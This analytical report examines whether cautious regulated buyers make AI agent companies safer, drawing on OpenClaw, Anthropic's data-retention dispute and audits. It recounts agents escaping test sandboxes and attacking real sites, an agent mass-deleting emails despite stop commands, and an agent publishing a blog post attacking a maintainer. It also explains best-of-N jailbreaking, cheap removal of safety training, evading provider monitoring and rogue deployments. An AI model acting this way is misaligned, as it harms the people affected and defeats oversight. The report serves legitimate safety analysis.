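Neither the developer's protections nor its terms stopped the agents on 20 October. The people under attack were the first to notice. Punto Informatico says someone informed Google, but it is not known whether Google has improved its protections. Trajectory Labs now recommends that researchers run such tests only in strictly isolated systems, even when the tests are not about cybersecurity.

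### Whether demanding customers make suppliers careful

The case of Irregular, the testing firm behind the incidents at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, shows that expert customers do not guarantee a careful supplier, since those four companies understand the dangers of agents better than almost any bank. Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it usually checks whether the fictional company names in its tests belong to anyone. In one test it missed a little-known website that shared its invented target's name, and in a handful of runs the model targeted the real site. Irregular told Axios that it has since fixed all the known problems, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*.

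Startups that sell agents have good reason to want cautious customers. One bank paying $1 million a year would bring in as much revenue as 50 small firms paying Artisan's average of $20,000. Cognition has gone furthest in seeking such customers. Goldman Sachs began testing Cognition's agent, Devin, in 2025 and planned to use hundreds of copies alongside the bank's roughly 12,000 programmers, with people supervising them. Cognition lets large customers run Devin inside their own cloud systems, where they control what it can access.

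Regulated buyers therefore affect what a successful startup builds. But Cognition added controls so that a bank could use more agents, and Goldman's plan would have increased the amount of autonomous work. Small buyers could also start using Devin for $20 by April 2025, down from $500 a month when it went on general sale in December 2024. A two-person company on the cheaper plan does not have Goldman's supervisors and is not subject to the bank's rules.

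Sales agents face a firmer barrier in finance, where American brokers generally need a senior member of staff to approve a message before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A broker could use Ava to draft such messages but not to send them unreviewed. This costs Artisan very little, because it can sell the unsupervised version to software companies, recruiters and estate agents, which have no such rule. Regulated buyers would slow these startups only if they made up so much of a startup's sales that it applied their limits to every customer. Artisan's 250 customers were nowhere near that concentrated, and even a startup that depended on a few banks could keep the limits as a setting in the plan it sells to banks.

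## OpenClaw and open-source agents

OpenClaw, the best-known open-source agent, is free to download, and anyone can change its code and run it on their own computer. It has no sales to lose, so there may be no buyer whose caution could matter, whereas a startup that sells agents can lose a bank's business.

### From side project to foundation

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. He renamed it Clawdbot, then Moltbot after Anthropic complained that the name was too close to Claude, and finally OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. That same week another entrepreneur opened Moltbook, a social network for agents, which drew much attention to the project. By early March about 247,000 people had bookmarked its code on GitHub, the site where programmers share software.

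Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on the project, according to Fortune (2026), and Meta, xAI and OpenAI all wanted to hire him. He joined OpenAI in February. He told reporters that the company had given the strongest guarantees of OpenClaw's independence, according to Hindustan Times' *This Viral AI Project Went From Side Hustle to Coveted Prize*. In his post *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future*, he also mentioned access to the latest models and research, and said he wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use".

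A non-profit foundation now runs the project. In its July announcement, OpenClaw said that OpenAI is a major donor, supports the project's model use and employs Steinberger to lead a related team, Claw Labs. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions at OpenClaw, so the foundation is not very independent of OpenAI. The licence protects users better than the foundation does, because anyone unhappy with the foundation can copy the code and continue developing it themselves.

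OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August with a simpler setup, as InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes. By November the foundation's chief architect was trying to win over large companies, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

### An agent that starts work by itself

The user installs a program called a gateway, which stays running on a laptop, a spare computer or a rented server. It connects a language model, usually one rented from a developer, to the user's files, browser, accounts and messaging apps. The user might send a WhatsApp message asking it to move a dentist's appointment. The gateway handles the request the way the software around a coding agent does.

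*Agents Unleashed* explains that OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files. One describes the user, another lists the available tools, and a third, SOUL.md, contains the rules for the agent's behaviour. Both the user and the agent can edit these files, so the agent can rewrite its own rules.

Another file, HEARTBEAT.md, specifies when and how the agent connects with different applications. By default, the gateway prompts the model about every half hour to check whether anything needs doing. The agent can therefore answer an email at 3 a.m. before its owner has seen it.

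Users can extend the agent with skills, which are folders of instructions and sometimes code for a particular task. Anyone can publish a skill on a site called ClawHub.

### Installations, exposed copies and malicious skills

Nobody has a reliable count of how many people use OpenClaw. The foundation claims 4.5 million "new claws" a week but does not explain how it counts them. At that rate, OpenClaw would need less than three weeks to pass Meta's Muse, which 10 million people had started using by late October. The 4.5 million probably includes repeat installations and short-lived copies that software creates automatically.

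Researchers have better figures for copies of OpenClaw that strangers can reach over the internet. Scanning services find these copies by contacting addresses across the internet and checking the responses for the title or icon of OpenClaw's control panel. In February 2026 the security firm SecurityScorecard found 24,034 copies by searching for the title and 40,214 by searching for the icon, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. Part of the difference arose because the number of exposed copies grew during the research. In October, Sabin (2026) reported in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* that Censys, another scanning company, had found more than 54,000 exposed control panels.

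These scans miss every copy on a laptop behind a home router, so they are a poor measure of total use. Attackers cannot necessarily take over an exposed copy. Techzine reports that attackers could run their own commands on 12,812 of the copies SecurityScorecard found, or 32 per cent. TechRadar's *AI agents like OpenClaw could do more harm than good* gives 63 per cent for the same research. The two figures may measure different things, but the lower one is safer to use because Techzine also gives the number of machines.

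Some copies of OpenClaw were exposed because it automatically trusted any connection from the same computer, as the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found. Many people put a second program in front of it to handle web traffic, which made every visitor look local (Mynavi News, *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を*, 2026). O'Reilly was able to collect passwords and private conversations from unprotected panels.

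Estimates of malicious skills also depend on the method. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites two counts from early 2026. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, about 12 per cent of the 2,857 it checked, and attributed nearly all of them to one campaign. The ToxicSkills study found 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills, or about 2 per cent. A single criminal can greatly raise a count like Koi Security's by uploading hundreds of near-identical skills, even if few people install them. Criminals were still using ClawHub in June, when *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new skills that included two programs for stealing data from Macs.

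Most reported weaknesses are more ordinary. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classifies 35.3 per cent of them as access problems, which include weak passwords, permissive defaults and agents that exceed their permissions, and 16.7 per cent as prompt injection and similar attacks. One user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

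### The inbox and the maintainer

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete or archive, and told it not to act until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small practice inbox, but her real one was much larger. The conversation grew too long for the model to take in at once, so OpenClaw replaced the earlier part with a summary that left out her instruction to wait for approval.

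The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued. She wrote on X that she had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" to shut it down. By then the agent had deleted or archived hundreds of emails. She called it a rookie mistake.

Yue understood the risks of agents far better than most users do, but this did not protect her. Her approval rule existed only as a sentence in the conversation. By contrast, when a bank requires a credit officer to sign each loan, its software blocks any loan without the signature, regardless of what is in the model's context.

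That same month, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change that would make part of Matplotlib, a free program for drawing graphs, faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer who helps decide what code goes into Matplotlib, rejected the change because the project requires a person to take responsibility for AI-written code and had set aside that simple task for newcomers.

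The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of guarding his territory out of insecurity. It later posted an apology. About a week afterwards, its operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously and claimed to have neither told the agent to write the post nor read it before publication. Nobody can confirm this, but the operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md file, which contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but nothing about attacking people.

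Shambaugh was not a customer of anyone involved, so he had no contract to cancel. At first he did not know whose agent it was.

### Limits without a buyer

When a bank is considering an agent, its staff can ask for logs, test the product and refuse to sign. Somebody who installs OpenClaw at home skips these checks, and an employee can install it on an office computer without telling anyone. SecurityScorecard linked exposed copies to organisations in finance, health care and government, so some regulated companies may have had agents that their compliance staff had never approved. The link is uncertain, since some of the copies could belong to contractors or customers.

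Employers can ban the software. Wired reported in February that a Meta executive had told his team to keep OpenClaw off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Such a ban works on equipment the company controls, but Yue's agent ran on her own Mac mini.

Governments have mostly given advice about OpenClaw. Belgium's cybersecurity centre, for example, warned about serious flaws in the software. But in March, China restricted its use by state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. This is the clearest case of regulated organisations holding back from OpenClaw, although the state made the decision for them. Meanwhile, several Chinese local governments were offering support to companies that built on OpenClaw.

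Safer default settings could protect more people, because most users never change them. Within days of its final name change, the project fixed the three serious flaws that SecurityScorecard listed, but most exposed copies were still running older versions. The Register, a technology news site, complained that version 2.0, though easier to install, still left the sandbox off by default.

The companies that supply the models have the most power over ordinary users. They can close accounts, as they can with startups, and change prices. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting people run OpenClaw on their Claude subscriptions and made them pay by use, saying that its subscriptions were not designed for that kind of use. Paying by use makes it expensive to run an agent that wakes up every half hour. If each check sends the model 20,000 tokens at $5 per million, 48 checks a day cost $4.80, or $144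 a month, before the agent does any work.

Anthropic made the change because of cost and capacity, not safety, and users could switch to another company. OpenAI was supporting the project at the time. The operator of MJ Rathbun also told Shambaugh that the agent used models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did.

### Models without a provider

Users can avoid providers by running an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can then cut off their access or read their requests. The model is still trained to refuse some requests, but those refusals are easy to remove. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed almost all of them from one of Meta's models for less than $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023).

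Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, though the gap is not large. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average. In September 2026 Xiaomi said its new open-weight model had scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the gap with what Anthropic or OpenAI use internally is wider.

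Hardware is also a barrier. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Even if each is compressed to half a byte, the model needs about 500 gigabytes of fast memory, while a good home graphics card has 24 or 32. Most hobbyists who want a strong open model therefore rent it from a hosting company, which can in principle cut them off too. But there are many such companies, and a determined user can rent servers and install the model privately.

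### How much catastrophic risk this adds

Loss of control is currently much less worrying with a hobbyist's agent than with one inside a frontier developer, for the same reasons as with a consumer's dot. If the hobbyist's agent runs on a rented model, the model's provider can also stop it.

Oversight is much worse, however, because nobody monitors a stray copy of OpenClaw on a cheap rented server. If its owner forgets about it but keeps paying the bill, it comes close to what METR calls a rogue deployment. Today such an agent would probably do nothing worse than check an old inbox every half hour. A much more capable model could do real damage there before anybody noticed, and switching the agent to one may take only a change to one setting.

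Large numbers of copies create another danger, because an attacker who finds one flaw or publishes one popular skill could control many of them at once. That would be a serious criminal tool but not by itself a catastrophe, since 54,000 hijacked computers is a modest number for ordinary cybercrime.

Misuse seems the more serious problem. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports that the security non-profit now scans daily for exposed copies of 15 tools that use agents to find and break into vulnerable systems with minimal human involvement. If the three-month estimate still holds, criminals will soon be able to run something close to today's best public models without monitoring, and will later gain the capabilities that OpenAI now limits to vetted users. A developer can delay this by withholding its weights, but only until somebody else publishes a comparable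 model.

### What developers took from OpenClaw

Developers copied ideas from OpenClaw. Nat Friedman, who leads product at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, said that Muse was heavily inspired by it, although Meta built Muse from scratch. Сизов (2026) reports in *Мета визнає, що схожість Muse та OpenClaw не є випадковістю* that Friedman's team loved OpenClaw and wanted something similar that could serve billions of people. Users noticed that Muse even has a SOUL.md file.

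The evidence about OpenAI is less direct. When Altman hired Steinberger, he said Steinberger's ideas about agents would "quickly become core to our product offerings". The dots that OpenAI launched later also look for work unprompted, though under tighter limits than OpenClaw. Microsoft and NVIDIA went beyond copying and built products directly on OpenClaw's code, though Microsoft had earlier advised people not to run OpenClaw on ordinary personal or work computers.

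In these cases, hobbyists with no compliance department showed that people wanted an agent that runs all the time, and large companies then sold safer versions. Business caution has also influenced OpenClaw itself. The foundation says Atlassian and other corporate partners pushed for better audit records and tighter handling of passwords, and Microsoft contributes its changes back to the shared code. Hobbyists get these improvements free but can switch off any control they find inconvenient.

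## Indirect ways buyers' caution could lower the risk

### The dispute over thirty days of records

In 2026 regulated buyers persuaded Anthropic to change one of its safety rules. Anthropic introduced the rule with Fable 5, which it released on 9 June. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, plus extra safeguards against cyberattacks and biological misuse. Under the rule, which Anthropic describes in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company would keep all prompts to these models and their answers for 30 days on every platform that offered them.

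The rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention, under which Anthropic checks each request and then discards it. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says that the new rule overrode any zero-retention agreement companies had negotiated, and that they could opt out only by not using the models.

Anthropic wanted the records because some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If a filter stops 99 per cent of the versions, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is

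1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

A month of records makes it easy to recognise about 297 refusals of nearly the same request, even though a single refusal means little. Use of stolen login details is also hard to detect from single requests, since each of the thief's requests can look like ordinary work. However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued only for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" and never explained why that had to be 30 days.

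Anthropic's staff could not normally read the records. If its automated systems flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could look at it, and a log they could not alter recorded each review. Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*.

Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day while its lawyers studied the rule, Reuters reported, citing The Verge. Banks, health care providers and law firms could not adopt the models at all, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). A law firm may have no right to let an outsider read a client's privileged papers. A bank that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its customers and rewrite contracts.

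Anthropic expected the policy to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a company report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Anthropic also wrote that the policy could seriously harm its business if competitors did not follow, and they did not. On 19 August OpenAI announced a way of checking for misuse across several interactions while still offering zero retention to eligible customers. By October, Anthropic's prospectus discussed the retention issues with Fable, as thezvi notes.

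On 1 September, 12 weeks after introducing the rule, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and answers, but they can store them in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the records for signs of serious misuse. If it finds any, the customer gets the details and decides what to do. Anthropic gets an alert but cannot see the data. An early version became available on 23 November.

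Most of the monitoring remained. Help Net Security concludes that customers objected to Anthropic doing the review, not to review itself. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that companies, which had long monitored employees for insider threats, wanted help monitoring their agents. But the new system depends on the customer having someone competent to read the alerts. A campaign spread over several companies may also be harder to spot when each company keeps its own records.

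The transition had a clearer drawback. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for internal applications until the new system was ready for them. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models subject to the rule, still described this option after Fable 5.2 came out in November. Filters that check each request still work for these customers, but nobody can search a month of their records for the patterns that Anthropic introduced the rule to find.

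This is stronger evidence of regulated buyers' influence than anything in Anthropic's sales figures, but the influence worked against a safeguard. The banks were cautious about who could see their data, and a safety monitor has to see data, so a cautious buyer can easily end up opposing it. OpenAI's rival offer probably also made the objections much harder to ignore. A buyer could not expect the same success with a demand that no competitor would meet.

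### A customer that wanted fewer limits

The Pentagon, by contrast, insisted in February 2026 on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to defence contractors. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the declaration was unlawful retaliation, according to the timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

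Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, or about 1.4 per cent of the company's run-rate revenue that February. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, though the supply-chain label might have cost it far more. Its refusal to drop a limit on its models is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a commercial loss to keep one. However, Anthropic set this limit itself, and the Pentagon was trying to remove it.

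A government could make itself safer by refusing to depend on one AI company, but the Pentagon used its buying power to demand more freedom for itself. The banks had very different aims, but they also asked Anthropic to give up some control over what happened to its models after the sale. Anthropic reached a compromise with the banks that preserved automated scanning, but treated the Pentagon's demand as a matter of principle. Neither dispute was about the agents that Anthropic runs itself.

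### Lost sales and the training budget

Cautious buyers could unintentionally slow a developer by spending less. A bank that doesn't use agents for lending buys fewer tokens, which leaves the developer with less money for training.

According to calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. It kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, or 66 cents after partners' fees and marketing. If regulated buyers supplied 20 per cent of its revenue and halved their spending, Anthropic would lose about $6.8 billion a year in sales, including between $4.5 billion and $5.8 billion that it could have spent on research.

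Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion in those six months on computing for training, research and internal use, or about $12 billion a year. On those figures, the boycott would cost it the equivalent of 38 to 49 per cent of that spending. The true share would be lower because Anthropic's computing bill has grown since June, but it would still be substantial.

The main objection is that a developer can spend more on research than it earns from sales. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, twice its revenue of $1.16 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Investors paid the difference. The company's reserves would now sustain it through years of a boycott, though a lasting fall in sales would eventually make investors less willing to fund it.

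There is also little sign of such a fall. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900 per cent, which means that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, even counting those who left.

### Computing power that customers leave unused

Lost sales could even help research for a while. Anthropic reserves computing power long before it knows how much its customers will need, and it must pay for most of it either way. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports a Reuters estimate, based on an earlier draft of the prospectus, that about 80 per cent of at least $518 billion in planned spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Customers, however, "can walk at any time", according to the headline of Kahn's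 *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). If they did, Anthropic would have spare chips, already paid for, that it could use for research.

How much this would help research depends on how developers divide their computing power. Anthropic treats it as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the prospectus, and does not disclose how it decides the split. Tom's Hardware estimated the split from the company's costs.

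| Share of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 5% | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 51% | 66% |
| Total cost | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Anthropic's sales rose 14-fold between these two periods, while the share of its computing that went to paying customers fell. Serving customers became much cheaper, so Anthropic could sell far more and still put a larger share of its computing into research. These shares are based on cost, so they may not match how the chips were divided. The prospectus also combines research with the company's own use of Claude, even though some internal uses, such as having an agent draft a marketing plan, have little to do with building the next model.

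In the same hypothetical boycott, regulated buyers halve their use, which frees a tenth of the capacity that serves paying customers. Assuming the 2026 shares, that is 2.7 per cent of Anthropic's total computing power. If all of it went to research, research would have about 4 per cent more computing power. OpenAI's researchers made a similar shift in August, when limits on one class of models led them to use more computing power on others.

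Anthropic might not give the freed capacity to its researchers, though. It says customer demand has consistently exceeded what it could serve, so it could sell the capacity to another customer within days. That customer might well be a software company with looser limits on its agents than the bank that left. Anthropic's research would then go on as before, and its customers' agents would have more freedom on average.

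A cautious bank's withdrawal could speed up research slightly at first, but should slow it over a longer period. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if sales stayed low it would order fewer chips, and its researchers would notice a year or more later. At the pace of progress METR found at Anthropic, research could advance a great deal in that year. Google is probably more exposed. It planned to put just over half of its 2026 investment in machine-learning computing into its Cloud business, so a fall in Cloud demand would free a larger share of its computing.

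### Tools built for customers

Developers could use the controls they build for banks on their own agents. A system that records an agent's actions, confines it to one folder or holds a command until somebody approves it works just as well on a research cluster. Once a developer has built such a system for customers, using it internally costs relatively little.

The software in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is a promising candidate for monitoring Anthropic's own research agents. It looks for offensive cyber activity and signs of stolen credentials over time, and Anthropic cites agents that act destructively on their own as one reason for such monitoring. Internal agents have already caused that kind of trouble at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic would not need the complicated arrangements for storage and encryption keys, because it owns its research agents' records.

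However, the public record mostly shows developers building controls for themselves and selling them later. Anthropic's staff were using auto mode before it became the default for many customers, and OpenAI modelled the monitoring it released with Astra on its internal system. Customers may pay for improvements to these tools, which the developer can then use, but it is hard to find a control that a bank requested and that later limited a developer's research agent.

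Developers may also fail to use the tools they have. At the time of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's customers had better-protected models than its researchers did. OpenAI had no rule requiring researchers to use the protection, and customers' purchases do not create such a rule.

Developers could also copy the banks' insistence on separating roles. Under the new safeguards, Anthropic runs the detection software while the bank holds the records, so neither can quietly do the other's job. A developer that uses agents itself runs them, keeps the records and decides which alerts matter. It could instead store its research agents' records under keys held by an outside evaluator, such as METR, so that a careless employee or a misbehaving agent could not delete them. The banks have shown that this kind of separation is practical on a large scale. Anthropic designed its version with more than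 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

### Fear of losing customers

A developer might also take fewer risks with its own agents because it fears that a public accident would drive buyers away. Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to this idea. It warns that Claude could enter other organisations' systems against a user's intentions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* also reports a warning that customers could sue over harm done by agents the customers themselves had configured or supervised. But companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of how much the company worries about the risk.

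Customers' behaviour in the summer of 2026 is better evidence. Anthropic gave them two reasons to be unhappy. In June it began keeping their data, and at the end of July it disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. The retention rule led Microsoft to restrict its own staff's use of the model, regulated companies to avoid it, and dozens of large companies to discuss a replacement. Nothing comparable seems to have followed the intrusions. OpenAI's business sales doubled in the quarter when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

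Each buyer's reaction makes sense. The retention rule affected a bank every day and could put it in breach of its own duties. An accident in a testing environment probably harmed somebody else, and the bank could reasonably leave that to the developer and the authorities. Some buyers may have asked hard questions in private, and Anthropic's quick response to the intrusions may have satisfied them. But a developer that studied its customers' behaviour that summer would have learned that mishandling their data would cost it more than an accident in testing.

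The wish to please customers can also weaken safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, as it prepared to sell shares, was trying to loosen some of the protections it had introduced with Mythos and Fable. Its customers were asking for fewer restrictions. Some of the protections may have been blocking harmless work, in which case loosening them would reduce safety only slightly. OpenAI, whose agents had caused the more notorious incident, sounded more worried that week. It was limiting the release of Astra, and Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, predicted that future agents would pay for their own computing power and escape full human control.

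### Audits and contract terms

Large buyers often inspect their suppliers, and bank regulators expect banks to do so. If a bank's contract required a developer to record everything its agents did, and the developer found it simplest to use one recording system for the whole company, the agents it used in its own research would be recorded too.

The data retention talks are a good test because the buyers had unusual power to set the terms. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks, spent months working with Anthropic. According to the center's president, Scott DePasquale, they settled who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look at the data. All four concern the bank's own data, and Anthropic's published terms include nothing about how it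 runs its research agents.

Audit reports usually cover only the service a supplier sells. Software companies often show business customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant checks the supplier's security controls, but the supplier defines which system the accountant examines. An agent rewriting training code on a separate cluster could be outside the audit even if it used the same model as the service.

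Contracts can also be weaker than they look. In June, companies that had negotiated zero data retention discovered that their agreements did not cover Anthropic's best models. They could keep using older models on the old terms, but a buyer that wants the newest model has to accept new terms. A bank that tried to cover the developer's internal agents in its contract would face the same problem every few months.

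The White House accord covers more of the companies' internal operations than any bank's published contract. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). An outside auditor examining a developer's internal controls could ask who approves an agent's access to the training computers, which a bank's accountant would rarely have reason to do.

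The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported the same month in *'Robust Internal Control'*. Its value will depend on whether the auditors can examine research as well as products, and on who sees their findings. Companies in most industries choose and pay their external auditors, which gives the auditors some reason to be lenient. In financial audits, shareholders and regulators limit that leniency, and the law, unlike a voluntary accord, sets out what auditors must check and punishes them for serious failures.

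Regulated buyers had no formal part in the accord, but they could make it more useful. A bank could refuse to renew a large contract unless it received the auditor's conclusions about internal agents, and could ask every developer for the same document. That would require little of the bank. It would also avoid the confidentiality problem in the retention dispute, because the auditor would examine the developer's records, not the bank's.

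### Demand for reliability

Regulated buyers may also affect which problems researchers work on. A bank needs an agent that stays within its permissions and accurately reports what it did. Research on those two problems would also make developers' internal agents safer, because it would improve the model and not only the bank's software. The most encouraging example is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on both.

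However, customers seem to have asked Anthropic for other things. Willing reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it said it had taken steps to address customers' feedback "on price, data retention, and safeguards". The results are easiest to see on price, as Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25 per cent compared with Fable 5. As with Opus 5.5, the lower price probably leads customers to give agents more work.

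Reliability itself can lead to more autonomy. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake at each step with probability *ε*. The longest job it can finish half the time has

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *ε*)

steps. With a 1 per cent error rate, *n* is about 69. If researchers cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent to satisfy a bank, *n* rises to about 693. The bank might use the better agent for the same short tasks, with fewer mistakes. The developer's own researchers could give it jobs ten times as long, with nobody checking until the end. Real errors are not independent, and an agent can often correct its own mistakes, but this is the ability that METR's time horizons measure.

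The effect therefore depends on which kind of reliability buyers pay for. Developers would work on agents that complete more tasks even without demand from banks, because such agents are more useful to everyone. Cautious buyers are the customers most likely to value an agent that stops at the limits of its permissions, even though it completes fewer tasks. A bank that wanted to influence research could ask a developer how often a new model oversteps its permissions when the surrounding software does not block it, and make its purchase depend on the answer.

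Financial companies already influence some security work. FIS, which provides technology to banks, says it is testing Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its models to find and fix security flaws. If this influence leads developers to spend more on defence, it could reduce the harm from cyberattacks, including attacks by escaped agents. But it also gives developers another reason to train models that are very good at finding flaws, and their own research agents would have the same skill.
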